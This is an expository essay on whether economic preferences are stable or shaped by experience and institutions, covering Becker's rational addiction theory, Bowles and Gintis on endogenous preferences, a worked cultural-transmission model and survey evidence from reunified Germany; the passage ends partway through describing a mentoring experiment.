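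In the usual theory, a firm in a perfectly competitive market gains nothing by advertising, because buyers know that its product is the same as everyone else's. In Stigler and Becker's model, competition can make advertising more worthwhile. If the jeweller had few rivals, the extra prestige she supplied might push the price of prestige down to £9 a unit, and the necklace would sell for only £108. This result holds only if competitive firms can still convince buyers that their products are different.

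The campaign lowers the price of prestige only in the buyer's mind, and Stigler and Becker allow that her knowledge may be "real or fancied", so they explain the purchase by a change in belief. If she learned that the necklace impressed nobody and still wanted it more than before the campaign, that would be evidence that the advertising had also changed her preferences.

Stigler and Becker say that people buy fashionable goods to gain social distinction, which depends partly on what others do. When other people dress better, a man's distinction falls, and he spends more to restore it. A general rise in incomes therefore raises his spending on fashion by more than a rise in his income alone, so they expect people in rich countries to be more concerned with fashion than people in poor ones. Fashion should also concentrate on goods that are visible and do not last long, such as clothes, rather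 than on goods such as car pistons. This explains why fashions exist and where they occur, but not why a particular style becomes fashionable.

### Models in which habits change preferences

Pollak's *Habit Formation and Dynamic Demand Functions* (1970) and a 1971 paper by C. C. von Weizsäcker had already modelled Marshall's listener by letting past consumption change her preferences directly.

In a simple model of this kind, the listener's utility is log(h − b) + log z, where b is the amount of music she has come to need, equal to half the hours she listened in the previous month. Her utility is highest when h = 50 + b/2. If she starts with no habit, she listens for 50 hours in the first month, 62.5 in the second and 65.6 in the third, and her hours approach 66⅔. The gradual change in her preferences eventually leads to the same division of time as doubling her skill.

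Habits also make her respond slowly to prices. If an hour of music comes to cost as much as two hours of anything else, she immediately cuts back from 66⅔ hours to about 42, then to about 33 after the old habit has worn off. An economist who saw only her eventual choices at various prices could describe them with a fixed utility function, 2 log h + log z. Von Weizsäcker conjectured that such a long-run utility function exists more generally, but Pollak's *Habit formation and long-run utility functions* gave a counterexample, so a fixed ranking cannot always describe the choices people eventually make when their preferences change.

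### Rational addiction

Becker and Murphy (1988), in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, put consumption capital inside the utility function itself. A smoker's utility at each moment is u(y, c, S), where c is her smoking, y is her consumption of everything else and S is the stock left by past smoking. Leaving out anything she does to run the stock down deliberately, it changes at the rate

dS/dt = c − δS,

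so smoking adds to it and it decays at rate δ. Von Weizsäcker (2005), in *The Welfare Economics of Adaptive Preferences*, uses essentially the same equation for the record of past consumption that determines a person's current preferences. He regards utilities at different values of that record as belonging to different preferences, so they cannot be compared. Becker and Murphy add them up over the smoker's whole life, with a discount for later years, and call her preferences stable because the function u never changes.

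A larger stock of past smoking makes the smoker worse off, but makes one more cigarette more valuable to her. Because she looks ahead, the full price of a cigarette includes both the shop price and the money value of later damage to her enjoyment and earnings. Becker and Murphy call her addicted if smoking more now leads her to smoke more later. This happens when the growing stock raises the value of the next cigarette by more than it raises the full price. It is more likely if she discounts the future heavily, because later damage then adds less to the full price.

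If the effect is strong enough, there is a critical stock below which her smoking dwindles to nothing and above which it grows, often to a high and steady level. A temporary shock can push someone above the critical stock. Becker and Murphy give the example of a soldier who starts using heroin under the stress of fighting in Vietnam and continues at home, though they note that most addicted veterans stopped after returning. The theory also implies that people end strong addictions abruptly, because cutting down a little makes the next dose less valuable, which makes it worth cutting down further.

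The 1977 and 1988 theories disagree about how addicts respond to higher prices. Stigler and Becker expected higher heroin prices and the imprisonment of dealers to have relatively little effect on how much addicts used. Becker and Murphy conclude that severe punishments that make heroin much more expensive greatly reduce long-run demand, because using less in one year reduces the accumulated past use that drives consumption in the next. Both theories assume stable preferences, so that assumption alone is not enough to predict how addicts will respond to a price change.

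Becker and Murphy proposed a test that separates their smoker from one who merely follows habit. If a government announces that it will raise the cigarette tax next year, their smoker cuts down now, because she expects to smoke less next year and a large stock will then be of less use to her. In the models of Pollak and von Weizsäcker, as Becker and Murphy describe them, the smoker is myopic and does not respond until the price rises. The listener with a simple habit also responded more in the long run than in the short run, so that pattern does not help to separate the theories.

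They also cite evidence that smokers look ahead. Eleven years after the US Surgeon General's 1964 report on smoking and health, the new information had reduced cigarette consumption per person by an estimated 34 per cent. Smoking among men aged 21 to 24 fell by more than a third, though the harm to them lay decades away. This is good evidence against complete myopia but weaker evidence for a consistent lifetime plan, because someone who gives the future too little weight may still react to news that cigarettes kill. Cigarette advertisements also disappeared from American television and radio in those years.

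In *An Empirical Analysis of Cigarette Addiction* (1994), Becker, Michael Grossman and Murphy tested the theory with American data on prices and sales. They found that people smoked less when future prices were higher, as the theory predicts, and that the long-run response to price was almost twice the short-run one.

In *An Empirical Analysis of Milk Addiction* (2004), Auld and Grootendorst applied the standard test for rational addiction to foods that nobody considers addictive, and found that milk, eggs and oranges all appeared to be rationally addictive. When a country's consumption changes slowly, each year's figure resembles those for the years before and after, which can produce a positive result even if consumers aren't planning ahead. A positive result from national totals is therefore weak evidence that they are.

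*Is Addiction "Rational"?* (Gruber and Köszegi, 2001) examined cigarette tax increases that American states had passed but that had not yet taken effect. Smokers responded in advance, which counts against the myopic habit models. But this doesn't show that smokers carry out consistent plans, because the paper's model of smokers who plan to quit and keep putting it off made many of the same predictions as the rational addiction model. The economist Makris adds that consumers are often not fully aware of how addictive a good will be for them, whereas the rational addict knows how today's use will affect tomorrow's wants.

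Becker generalised the approach in *Accounting for Tastes* (1996) by adding two stocks to the utility function: personal capital, which comes from a person's own past consumption and experiences, and social capital, which comes from the influence of other people. The person's ranking of ordinary goods changes with these stocks, so preferences over goods are endogenous. Only the extended utility function, which ranks combinations of goods and stocks, remains exogenous and stable.

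### Is "consumption capital" only a new name for taste?

A person who liked chocolate ice cream last year and likes vanilla this year would ordinarily say that her tastes had changed. Mises Daily, an Austrian-school outlet, uses this example to object that Stigler and Becker eliminate changes of taste only by definition, by calling them changes in consumption capital. Rosenberg (1985), in *Prospects for the Elimination of Tastes from Economics and Ethics*, calls Becker's theory a rearrangement of ordinary consumer theory, because the ordinary theory can be derived from it. The editor of the journal that published the 1977 paper had joked about this point, suggesting the subtitle "There's no arguing over differences in the household production functions" in a letter that Freedman (2016) reproduces in a chapter also titled *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*.

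The objection is correct for the listener as long as the economist has data only on her listening hours. For advertising, Stigler and Becker fairly reply that their treatment is more than a change of language, because it has new implications for which firms will advertise.

Becker and Murphy make a similar reply about addiction. They contrast their theory with those in which two personalities compete to control the addict, so that one joins Alcoholics Anonymous and the other goes to the bar. Their theory does differ from these, because their addict has one consistent plan. But the reply does not answer the view that the addict is a single person whose preferences change and who foresees the change. If she judges each future year by the preferences she will have then, and adds the years up as Becker and Murphy do, she will behave exactly like their addict. If she judges those years by her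 present preferences, she may pay today to keep cigarettes out of reach later. The two theories then predict different behaviour because she evaluates her future differently, whether S is called a skill or a taste.

The remaining question is which preferences are basic. Strohmaier and Messerli (2023), in *Preference Change*, distinguish fundamental preferences from those that derive from them. A child who wants to be a firefighter and becomes a tax accountant may only have learned more about the two jobs, but they argue that fundamental preferences sometimes change as well. Bradley (2008), in *Becker's thesis and three models of preference change*, formalises the alternatives. In his first model, new information explains every change in preference. The second also allows the agent's prior beliefs to change, and only the third allows her fundamental desires to change. Becker's thesis is plausible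 for the listener, who may have wanted appreciation all along. It is much harder to apply to the sybarites whom Robbins's preacher converts to asceticism. If they used to rank holiness below pleasure and now rank it above, their preferences over commodities have changed, and not just their skill at producing holiness.

### Could any behaviour refute it?

Jacobs (2016), in *Accounting for Changing Tastes*, argues that whether preferences are stable is strictly a matter of definition, because an economist can always add whatever else changed, observed or not, to the utility function. His main example of an unobservable addition is human capital in the 1977 paper. An economist could use the same method to describe any behaviour, including an AI system's, as maximising a fixed utility function. The paper's editor at the journal had complained in his letter that the sections on addiction, habits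 and fads did not appear to yield any refutable hypotheses, though he liked the one on advertising.

Stigler and Becker concede that their thesis cannot be proved directly, and that anyone can list behaviour it cannot yet explain, such as why so few modern societies allow a man several wives. Economists can, however, test particular models built on it. A model that specifies how skill builds up and how to measure it could fail, as could the prediction that smokers respond to taxes not yet in force. But an economist could then keep the assumption of stable preferences and change the production function instead. Becker kept the general thesis through one such change, when he reversed his view of how addicts respond to prices.

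Theories of changing preferences have the same weakness if preferences may change freely. To be testable, either approach needs a rule, fixed in advance, for how the unseen variable will change. Pollak's and von Weizsäcker's models have such a rule, as does Becker and Murphy's.

### Impatience and differences between people

A person who cares less about dinner next year than about dinner tonight will care more about next year's dinner as it gets closer. Stigler and Becker count this as a shifting taste. In a footnote, they concede that applying stable preferences consistently implies a discount rate of zero, meaning that people weight a year's consumption the same however far off it is. This conflicts with the common observation that people are impatient. They reply that they know of no significant behaviour that assuming impatience has helped to explain.

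Becker abandoned that reply in 1988, when he made impatience one of the main causes of addiction in his theory. Becker and Murphy partly reconcile the two positions by noting that people with few years left to live act somewhat as if they were impatient. Someone with ten years left who does not discount the future at all behaves roughly like an immortal who discounts it by 10 per cent a year.

The original concession was probably unnecessary if stability means that a person's ranking of outcomes stays the same. Someone who discounts by 10 per cent a year gives 2031 about 10 per cent less weight than 2030, whether she makes the comparison in 2026 or 2029, so her ranking of what happens in those years never reverses. Her ranking can reverse if she instead counts anything that is not immediate at half its value. Today she prefers £110 in thirty-one days to £100 in thirty, since she halves both.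 In thirty days she will prefer the £100, because it will be immediate and the £110, still a day away, will count as only £55. Gruber and Köszegi's procrastinating smoker has preferences of this kind, which no constant discount rate can reproduce.

The claim that people have similar preferences is harder to defend. Stigler and Becker attribute differences in behaviour to differences in skill, education and income. They say, for example, that educated people listen to more good music because education makes an hour of listening more productive. This may be right, but two sisters can have the same lessons and equally good ears, yet only one may care for music. Stigler and Becker admit that they cannot explain why some people become addicted to alcohol and others to Mozart, and welcome explanations from any discipline.

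Becker and Murphy partly explain differences in addiction without assuming differences in preference. In their theory, people with the same utility function can end up with different addictions because one of them went through a divorce or had friends who smoked. But they also suggest that educated people smoke less because patient people stay in school longer. Differences in patience are differences in preference, so this explanation is consistent with the claim that preferences are stable but not with the claim that they are similar. It also doesn't explain where patience comes from. Schools and other institutions that form people's wants may be one source.

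### A rule for research

Stigler and Becker's main defence is that economists should choose between their approach and the usual one by comparing how productive each is for analysis. This does not require preferences to be literally fixed. They even call their hypothesis trivial, since it "merely asserts" that economists should apply standard economic logic as widely as possible. It is valuable because it stops economists from giving up on that logic too soon. According to the chapter *George Stigler*, Stigler wanted a new theory to be general, manageable and congruent with reality, and the hypothesis does well on the first two criteria.

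The rule has a mixed record. It led economists to look for search costs behind habits, and it produced a test of whether smokers look ahead. It did less well with heroin, where economists following it produced two theories with opposite conclusions about price. Its success also depends on what the economist wants to know. Whether people gained a skill or a preference may not matter for predicting how many hours they will listen to music next year, but it matters a great deal to someone deciding whether to print programme notes.

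Stigler and Becker were comparing their rule with the practice of mentioning a change in taste and saying no more about it. In 1973, Becker and Robert Michael had defended assuming stable preferences by arguing that no social science had a well-developed theory of how preferences form. Jacobs thinks this claim is now indefensible because economists have models of habits, status and social influence that specify how preferences change. A model that specifies how each month's listening alters next month's preferences can also be tested against data.

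## How could institutions and experience change what people want?

In the habit models of Pollak and von Weizsäcker, a person's past purchases change her preferences. Those purchases depend on what is for sale, what it costs and what work she does to pay for it. Gintis (1972) argued in *A Radical Analysis of Welfare Economics and Individual Development* that economists should therefore treat preferences as partly a product of economic institutions. In his account, a person's welfare depends on what kind of person she is as well as on what she has, and the economy influences both.

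John Stuart Mill had already argued that people's wants develop and that political and cultural institutions can help or hinder this, but he left out economic institutions. Albert and Hahnel quote Gintis's parody of this position, which imagines a society devoted to spiritual growth. Its welfare expert works out in detail how to organise society for that purpose, but assumes that people will meet their material needs in informal groups. He therefore concludes that the ideal society has no industry.

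According to a memoir by his friend and co-author Samuel Bowles, *Herbert Gintis and the societal origins of preferences* (2023), Gintis accepted that parents, teachers and advertisers deliberately shape what others want, but thought that daily activity had a more pervasive and less visible influence. People who cannot afford concerts or recordings, for example, do not develop a taste for classical music. Similarly, a brutalising job is unpleasant and also damages the worker's development. *Herb Gintis on economics and welfare, political economy, and evolution* (2025) describes a less direct influence, in which parents and teachers raise children for the kind of economy in which they expect the children to work.

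Gintis conceded that social scientists could not yet measure any of this. Becker later called Gintis's work "pioneering", but thought an "excessive ideological slant" had marred it.

### A test for a changed preference

In his 1998 survey, Bowles defined preferences as reasons for behaviour, a much broader category than a ranking of outcomes. The definition covers values, habits, addictions and how a person interprets the choice in front of her. It also covers her sense of whether she can influence what happens to her, which looks more like a belief. In *Social Preferences, Homo Economicus and Zoon Politikon*, Bowles and Gintis (2005) later defined a belief as a person's conception of how an act relates to an outcome, and "my efforts make a difference" fits that definition well.

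Bowles also proposed a test for whether an institution has changed someone's preferences. The change must help explain what the person does outside that institution. Suppose a factory starts docking the pay of anyone who arrives late, and a worker who was often late becomes punctual. Her old preferences can explain this, because lateness now costs her money. If she is still late for choir practice, where nobody fines her, she is probably avoiding the fine at work. If she now arrives at choir on time, and stays punctual after moving to a job without fines, avoiding the fine can't explain her punctuality.

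Researchers can separate a new preference from a response to incentives by observing behaviour where the incentives are absent. This test does not rule out a change in belief, since a worker who is punctual outside the factory may have learned there that people resent lateness. Researchers also need to know how punctual she was before she took the job, because punctual people may be more willing to work for strict employers.

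Bowles gives several reasons why behaviour learned in one setting might spread to others. People often come to like things simply through repeated exposure. They also reuse methods that have worked for them. Paul Breer and Edwin Locke gave people different sets of tasks and then measured values that seemed unrelated to them. In less than four hours, the tasks changed attitudes ranging from views on how best to organise a work group to abstract values about the individual and society. Finally, people tend to bring their opinions into line with what they do. The psychologist Leon Festinger gave the example of a worker who becomes a foreman. Giving orders conflicts with the opinions he held as a worker, so he soon adopts those of other foremen.

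### Acquiring a taste like an accent

Someone who notices how much concertgoers enjoy classical music may try to learn to enjoy it too. She chooses the new preference to get something she already wants, which fits Becker's account of listening as an investment. But a man who moves abroad for work may come home with a different accent and a liking for food he once found strange, without having tried to acquire either. Bowles thinks people acquire most preferences in this second way, by processes that may be intentional but need not be.

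He cites the linguist William Labov, who concluded from an intensive study of speech in Philadelphia that people learn their basic language from friends and competitors rather than from teachers or radio announcers. Studies of consumers found that personal contact did considerably more than advertising to make people switch brands of food and soap. Ethnic groups keep distinctive tastes in food, yet children's tastes are only very weakly related to their own parents', which suggests that children acquire them from the wider group.

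None of this shows that people acquire moral values the way they pick up an accent. If they do, economists who want to predict people's values need to know whom those people spend time with, as well as what they would gain by changing their values.

### Framing and rewards

Bowles identifies five routes by which economic institutions may affect preferences. The first is framing, in which an institution changes how people see a choice without changing the options. Elizabeth Hoffman and her colleagues studied this in 1994 with two games for dividing money. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes a split, and if the other rejects it, both get nothing. In the dictator game, the second player cannot reject the split. Some proposers got their role by chance and were told to divide $10. Others won the role by doing well in a trivia quiz, and the experimenters described the game to them as an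 exchange. Proposers in this more market-like version offered significantly less in both games. In the ultimatum game, they may have expected the other player to accept less, but that cannot explain the lower offers in the dictator game.

This does not meet Bowles's own test. He suggests that the market-like setting brings out a selfish response people already have. A choice made there might become a habit and continue elsewhere, but he knew of no evidence that it does. Bowles (2011) draws the distinction explicitly in *A cultural-institutional market failure*, where preferences are state-dependent if they vary with the situation and endogenous if the institution affects which values people learn.

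The second route is the effect of rewards on motivation. In 1974, William Upton reported a field experiment with 1,261 prospective blood donors in Kansas City and Denver, some of whom were offered payment. Among people who had often given blood before, the offer made donation substantially less likely. Among people with little previous interest, it seemed to make donation more likely, but the effect was not statistically significant.

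Economists call the fall in motivation crowding out. Psychologists such as Edward Deci explain it by people's desire to feel competent and self-determined, which payment can frustrate when they would have done the task anyway. Bowles warns against treating this as an objection to markets in particular, because symbolic rewards, punishments and close supervision seem to have similar effects. The wide choice that markets often offer may also make people feel more self-determined. The evidence does not show how best to get people to do work they would rather avoid.

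Upton's donors decided while the money was on offer, so the result does not show that payment would have made them less willing to give blood a year later, when nobody was paying. They may have cared about helping as much as ever but disliked looking mercenary. The effect of payment also varies. Sethi, in *Sam Bowles on Endogenous Preferences*, notes that modest payments raised vaccination rates in Sweden, whereas a randomised trial in the United States found negative effects among people hesitant about vaccines.

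### Norms

The third route is the evolution of norms. Bowles uses the term "nice traits" for behaviour that benefits the people one deals with, such as keeping a promise when nobody can enforce it. Such traits survive more easily when people deal with the same partners repeatedly and can punish a cheat, or when they can easily find out how someone has treated others. They also survive more easily when cooperative people mostly meet each other, or when groups with many cooperative people prosper and their ways spread. Bowles argues that anonymous markets, which anyone can easily enter or leave, weaken all four conditions.

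Ernst Fehr, Simon Gächter and Georg Kirchsteiger studied trust in an experimental labour market that Bowles and Gintis describe. An "employer" offered a wage and asked for a certain effort, but the "employee" who accepted could choose any effort from 0.1 to 1 without penalty. The employer earned 100 times the effort, minus the wage. The employee earned the wage minus a cost that rose from 0 at the lowest effort to 18 at the highest. If everyone cared only about their own money, employers would offer a wage of 1 and employees would choose an effort of 0.1. The employer would then earn 9 and the employee 1. Instead, employees earned 35 on average and chose more effort when offers were more generous. However, only 26 per cent of employees delivered all the effort they had promised.

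When the experimenters added monitoring and fines for proven shirking, effort fell significantly. They interpret this as showing that explicit incentives can destroy the willingness to return a favour. As with Hoffman's games, though, the fines may have changed only how people behaved while the fines applied.

In the early twentieth century, households in Peru's central highlands owed their village a quota of labour for building roads and irrigation. As people left to work in distant mines, they sent cash instead. Richer peasants sold their crops further away and depended less on their neighbours. The village could no longer enforce the obligation, and the practice declined. Bowles suggests that the growth of markets eroded the norm. But losing enforcement also changed villagers' incentives, so they could have stopped working for the village without valuing cooperation any less. To meet his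 test, they would also have to become less helpful in ways the village had never enforced.

Later evidence on whether markets make people less socially minded is mixed. In laboratory experiments, Carpenter (*Endogenous Social Preferences*, 2005) found that anonymity and market competition did so. But Bowles and Gintis report that in fifteen small-scale societies, those more involved in markets shared more in experimental games.

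### Jobs and schools

The fourth route is through the tasks people do. The sociologist Melvin Kohn and his colleagues surveyed male employees in the United States, Japan and Poland. Men who decided for themselves how to do their work also valued self-direction more in their children and in their leisure. Since men who already valued self-direction could have sought out such jobs, Kohn's group also followed men over time, and found that jobs and values influenced each other.

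Robert Karasek studied Swedish workers between 1968 and 1974, when employers were experimenting with job design. Workers whose jobs became more passive also became more passive in their leisure and in politics, while those whose jobs became more active became more active in both. The result was significant in eight of nine groups, after allowing for education and family background.

This comes much closer to meeting Bowles's test, because the behaviour changed outside the workplace. But the workers still had the jobs, which could have affected their constraints or beliefs rather than their preferences. Someone with a draining job may have less energy for political meetings, and someone whom nobody consults at work may conclude that politicians won't listen to him either.

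Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer came closer still to showing that an institution can change what people want, by removing it and observing what they did next. Groups of five played a game in which they could contribute to a common fund. In the standard version, each player earns the most by giving nothing. In a modified version, the experimenters assigned payoffs at random, so that each player did best by contributing as much as possible. After eight rounds of one version or the other, every group played seven rounds of the standard game. Among the groups that could talk before each round, those that had started with the modified version gave significantly less than those that had played the standard version throughout, and their answers to a questionnaire suggested that fairness mattered less to their choices. Frohlich and Oppenheimer argue that the modified game rewarded self-interest,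 so players had no practice in thinking about fairness. Players in the standard game may instead have learned to trust each other, since the groups stayed together.

The fifth route is cultural transmission, in which people acquire values from each other. Economic institutions affect it partly by shaping how adults raise children. A comparison of 79 mostly non-literate societies found that how a society made its living was a good predictor of whether it raised children to be compliant or assertive. In modern economies, schools do much of this child-rearing.

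Gintis found that better cognitive skills explain only a modest part of why people with more schooling earn more. As a doctoral student, Bowles had heard something similar from managers in Nigeria, who paid men with four years of primary school much more to unload trucks than men with no schooling. The two economists suspected that schools develop other traits that employers value.

Richard Edwards and Peter Meyer provided some evidence in the 1970s. Edwards asked employees to rate their colleagues' personalities. Supervisors favoured workers whose colleagues described them as dependable and punctual over those described as creative and independent. Meyer found virtually the same pattern in high-school grades, after allowing for test scores. In his memoir, Bowles calls this a "stunning confirmation" of the idea that schools prepare pupils for workplace hierarchies. His judgement in 1998 was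 more cautious and better supported. He wrote that the studies were not a satisfactory basis for generalising, and that nobody knew whether schools produce the traits they reward. A school that only rewarded pupils who were already punctual would show the same pattern.

### A model of who copies whom

In a comparison by the anthropologist Robert Edgerton, farmers in mainly pastoral tribes valued independence almost twice as much as farmers in mainly farming tribes. People's values therefore seem to depend on their own work and also on what is common around them. Bowles includes this second influence in a formal model of cultural transmission.

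Everyone in a large population has one of two traits, x or y, and a share p have x. In each period, people meet in pairs and act according to their traits, and the pair's actions determine what each person receives. At the end of the period, the next generation copies the traits of the present one. Bowles suggests picturing single parents with one child each. A child who doesn't grow up to be like the parent has copied someone else, such as a teacher or a friend.

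Let b(x) and b(y) be the average payoffs to people with each trait. The number of copies that each person with trait x leaves is

r(x) = 1 + ασ(p − k) + (1 − α)[b(x) − b(y)],

and the number for trait y is

r(y) = 1 − ασ(p − k) − (1 − α)[b(x) − b(y)].

The term with σ represents conformism. If the share with trait x is above k, people tend to copy x because it is common, and σ measures the strength of that tendency. The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets how much conformism matters relative to payoffs. The share with trait x in the next period is then

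p′ = p r(x) / [p r(x) + (1 − p) r(y)].

When both traits are present, their shares stay constant if r(x) = r(y), which means that

ασ(p − k)/(1 − α) = b(y) − b(x).

A trait that benefits people less than the alternative can therefore survive if enough people copy it because it is common. The share of people with each trait also stays constant if everyone has the same one, since nobody has a different one to copy.

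Economic institutions can change payoffs, how people copy one another, or who meets whom. Bowles represents who meets whom by δ, the degree to which people meet their own type more often than they would by chance. It is zero when everyone meets at random. If p is the share of people with trait x, someone with trait x meets another x with probability δ + (1 − δ)p, while someone with trait y meets an x with probability (1 − δ)p.

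For example, suppose pairs of people in a valley come across goods worth 1. Two sharers get ½ each. A grabber who meets a sharer takes everything, and two grabbers fight and each lose ½. Let α = ½, σ = 0.3 and k = ½. At first, people deal mostly within their own villages, and δ is 0.2.

With these numbers, 90 per cent of the population can remain sharers. A sharer meets another sharer with probability 0.92 and earns 0.46 on average. A grabber meets a sharer with probability 0.72 and earns 0.72 − 0.28 × ½ = 0.58 on average. Grabbers earn 0.12 more, but the conformism term favours sharing by the same amount, 0.3 × (0.9 − 0.5) = 0.12.

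Now suppose a regional market opens and people start to meet at random. Sharers meet sharers less often, and their average payoff falls to 0.45. Grabbers meet sharers more often, and theirs rises to 0.85. Each sharer now leaves 1 + 0.15 × 0.4 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.86 copies, and each grabber leaves 1.14. In the next period, the share of sharers is 0.9 × 0.86/(0.9 × 0.86 + 0.1 × 1.14), or about 87 per cent.

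| Periods since the market opened | Sharers | Copies per sharer | Copies per grabber |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.0% | 0.86 | 1.14 |
| 1 | 87.2% | 0.87 | 1.13 |
| 2 | 83.9% | 0.88 | 1.12 |
| 3 | 80.5% | 0.89 | 1.11 |

After ten periods, about 60 per cent are sharers, and the proportion continues to fall towards 50 per cent. The only change is in who meets whom. The payoffs in each kind of meeting are the same as before, and nobody has argued for selfishness.

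Stronger conformism can reverse the result. If σ is 3 instead of 0.3, sharing still spreads from 90 per cent towards the whole population after the market opens, because people copy the majority even though grabbing has the higher payoff. If only 40 per cent had been sharers when the market opened, sharing would have died out. Two regions with identical markets could therefore end up with different values if they started with different proportions of sharers.

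The model explains how a behavior spreads, but it doesn't show whether people's wants have changed, because its calculations are the same whether sharers care about others or only expect to meet other sharers. To conclude that preferences changed, an economist would need evidence that people who grew up after the market opened are less generous in other settings.

### Markets and attitudes to risk

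In the sharing example, influence runs only from the market to people's traits. *A Theory of Markets, Institutions and Endogenous Preferences* (Palacios-Huerta and Santos, 2004) lets influence run both ways in a general-equilibrium model, which solves for everyone's choices and all prices together. Markets in the model are incomplete, meaning people cannot insure against every risk. Their attitudes to risk depend on how much market risk they face, which risks they cannot insure and what uncertainty they face outside markets. Those attitudes then affect what people buy and sell, and therefore the prices and risks they face. The paper also presents evidence that risk aversion responds to market arrangements.

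A simpler example shows how treating preferences as fixed can lead to wrong predictions. Under a standard rule, a saver puts a share s = m/(av) of her wealth into a risky fund, where m is the fund's expected return above that of a safe account, v is the variance of its returns and a is her risk aversion. Suppose that holding more of the fund makes her more risk-averse, so that a = 1 + 2s. If m and v are both 0.04, she settles at s = 0.5 and a = 2. If m then rises to 0.075, an economist who treats her risk aversion as fixed at 2 will predict that she puts about 94 per cent of her wealth into the fund. She actually settles at 75 per cent, because her risk aversion rises to 2.5. In a general-equilibrium model, other savers' caution would also affect the fund's price and therefore its return.

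Bowles describes a similar loop between markets and civic values. More use of markets makes these values less common, which in turn leads people to rely more on markets, because markets work relatively well among the self-interested. Market use and civic values can settle at levels where neither changes further. In a related model, he finds there may be several such combinations.

### How strong was the evidence?

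In 1998, Bowles thought that most of his five effects were plausible and consistent with substantial evidence, but admitted that few had evidence that would "convince a confirmed skeptic". He wrote that economists knew very little about who acquires which trait from whom. They also did not know how a trait learned in one setting spreads to other settings, or how long it lasts once the original setting is gone. His test depends on the answers to those last two questions.

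The claim that preferences are endogenous has since become much less controversial. In his memoir, Bowles writes that anyone who makes it now risks being called banal rather than wrong. The details are less settled. In *The Devil is in the Details*, Kranton (2017) writes that most studies show incentives leading to worse social outcomes, while the mechanism "remains largely hidden". She urges economists to collect less traditional data and to study local institutions and norms, because payment means different things in different societies.

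## How much do measured preferences change, and what changes them?

Since 1998, economists have found evidence in Germany on how long changed preferences last after their cause is gone. They surveyed people who had lived under communism until 1990 and ran a trial that offered some schoolchildren a mentor for a year. Psychologists and economists have also retested large numbers of people to see whether their attitudes to risk and delay stay the same.

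### East and West Germans after reunification

*Good-Bye Lenin (Or Not?)* (Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln, 2007) compared East and West Germans' views on the welfare state after reunification in 1990. East Germans had lived under communism for up to 45 years. Germany was divided because it lost the Second World War, not because people in the East wanted more state support than people in the West, so the study could treat the economic system as imposed from outside.

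The main data come from the German Socio-Economic Panel, a large survey that interviews the same households every year. In 1997 and 2002, interviewers asked who should be responsible for the financial security of five groups: the unemployed, the sick, families, the old and people who need care. The possible answers ranged from "only the state" to "only private forces". An answer of "only" or "mostly" the state counts as pro-state.

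In 1997, East Germans were 15 to 18 percentage points more likely to give a pro-state answer than West Germans of similar age, education, income and employment. By 2002, the gap had shrunk by 3.6 to 6.5 points, depending on the group. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln forecast that the two populations would take one to two generations to converge completely.

That forecast now looks too optimistic. When interviewers repeated the question in 2017, only the gap over support for the unemployed had narrowed significantly since 2002. The gap over support for the sick had fallen by 1.5 points in fifteen years and was still 9.8 points. At that rate of 0.1 points a year, it would take another 98 years to close. A linear projection that far ahead is unreliable, but the original forecast also assumed a constant rate, and convergence has since slowed.

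The later narrowing also came mostly from younger people, whose views differ less between East and West, replacing older ones, rather than from individuals changing their minds. Among the 2,327 people who answered in all three years, the East-West gap over support for the unemployed shrank by only 0.5 points between 2002 and 2017, compared with 6.8 points in the whole sample of about 24,800 people.

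West Germans became more pro-state on all five questions between 1997 and 2017. After 2002, East Germans who remained in the survey moved roughly in step with them, so the gap between the two groups hardly changed even though both groups' answers did.

The gap is largest among people born before 1946, who spent the longest time under different systems. Older people are more pro-state than younger people in the East but less pro-state in the West, as we would expect if longer exposure to communism had a larger effect. The effect did not depend on supporting the regime, since East Germans who had joined the demonstrations or opposition movements of 1989 and 1990 were still more pro-state in 1997 than West Germans on four of the five questions.

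The comparison has several weaknesses. The two regions already differed in some ways before the division, and the people who left the East between 1949 and 1961 were probably not a random selection, because those who disliked state control had more reason to go. The emigrants came from the older cohorts, so their departure could also help explain why the gap is largest in those cohorts. The first answers date from seven years after reunification, by which time many East Germans had lost their jobs. Controlling for regional unemployment cuts the estimated effect of an eastern background by roughly a quarter to a third.

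It is also unclear how much of the gap is a difference in preferences. *The Effects of Communism on Popular Preferences* (2006), the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary of the working paper, attributes about a third of it to the East having become poorer under communism and now gaining from redistribution, which is a difference in constraints. East Germans were also much more likely to think that social conditions, rather than effort, determine how people fare, which is a difference in beliefs. The surveys are good evidence that decades under a different system had a lasting effect on what people think the state should do, but weaker evidence that it changed how people rank outcomes.

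People born between 1990 and 1999 never lived under communism, but in a sample of fewer than 900 of them, those with at least one East German parent were more likely to want the state to support families and the old, though the evidence on the old was weaker. Differences on the other three questions were too small to distinguish from chance. Being born in the East made no measurable difference once parents' origin was taken into account. The young people's answers also correlated strongly with their parents', so political views may pass from parent to child more directly than the tastes in food that Bowles discussed.

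### What comparisons between societies can't show

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich and his colleagues ran the games that Bowles and Gintis cited in fifteen small-scale societies. People shared more in the societies that were more involved in markets. This result would count against the claim that markets erode generosity if markets caused the difference.

But the causation could run the other way, because generous people may find it easier to trade with strangers. A third factor, such as a religion shared with neighbouring peoples, could encourage both trade and sharing. People who trade regularly may also interpret the game differently from those who rarely trade, seeing it as an exchange with a customary fair price. With only fifteen societies, researchers can control for only a few of the differences between them.

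A made-up example shows how such a comparison can mislead. Suppose that 50 of 100 children share half of their sweets, the other 50 share 30 per cent, and having a mentor makes no difference. If 40 of the more generous children sign up for a mentor but only 10 of the others do, the mentored children will share (40 × 50 + 10 × 30)/50 = 46 per cent on average, and the rest will share (10 × 50 + 40 × 30)/50 = 34 per cent. A researcher who compared the two groups would wrongly conclude that mentoring raised sharing by 12 percentage points.

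If the researcher instead tosses a coin for each child, both groups will share about 40 per cent. The coin also balances, on average, everything else that might affect sharing, including things nobody has thought to measure. The groups can still differ by chance, but researchers can calculate how large that difference is likely to be, and it shrinks as the number of children grows. Nobody can randomly assign markets or communism to many societies. Germany's division came closer to random assignment than most comparisons do, but it produced only two societies to compare.

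### Mentors for schoolchildren

In *The Formation of Prosociality* (2018), Kosse, Deckers and colleagues used random assignment to test whether a child's social environment affects generosity. In 2011, they wrote to families in Bonn and Cologne with children aged seven to nine. Of the families who were interested, 590 had a low income, a single parent, or parents without qualifications for university. The researchers offered a mentor to 212 of these families, chosen at random, and used the other 378 as a control group.

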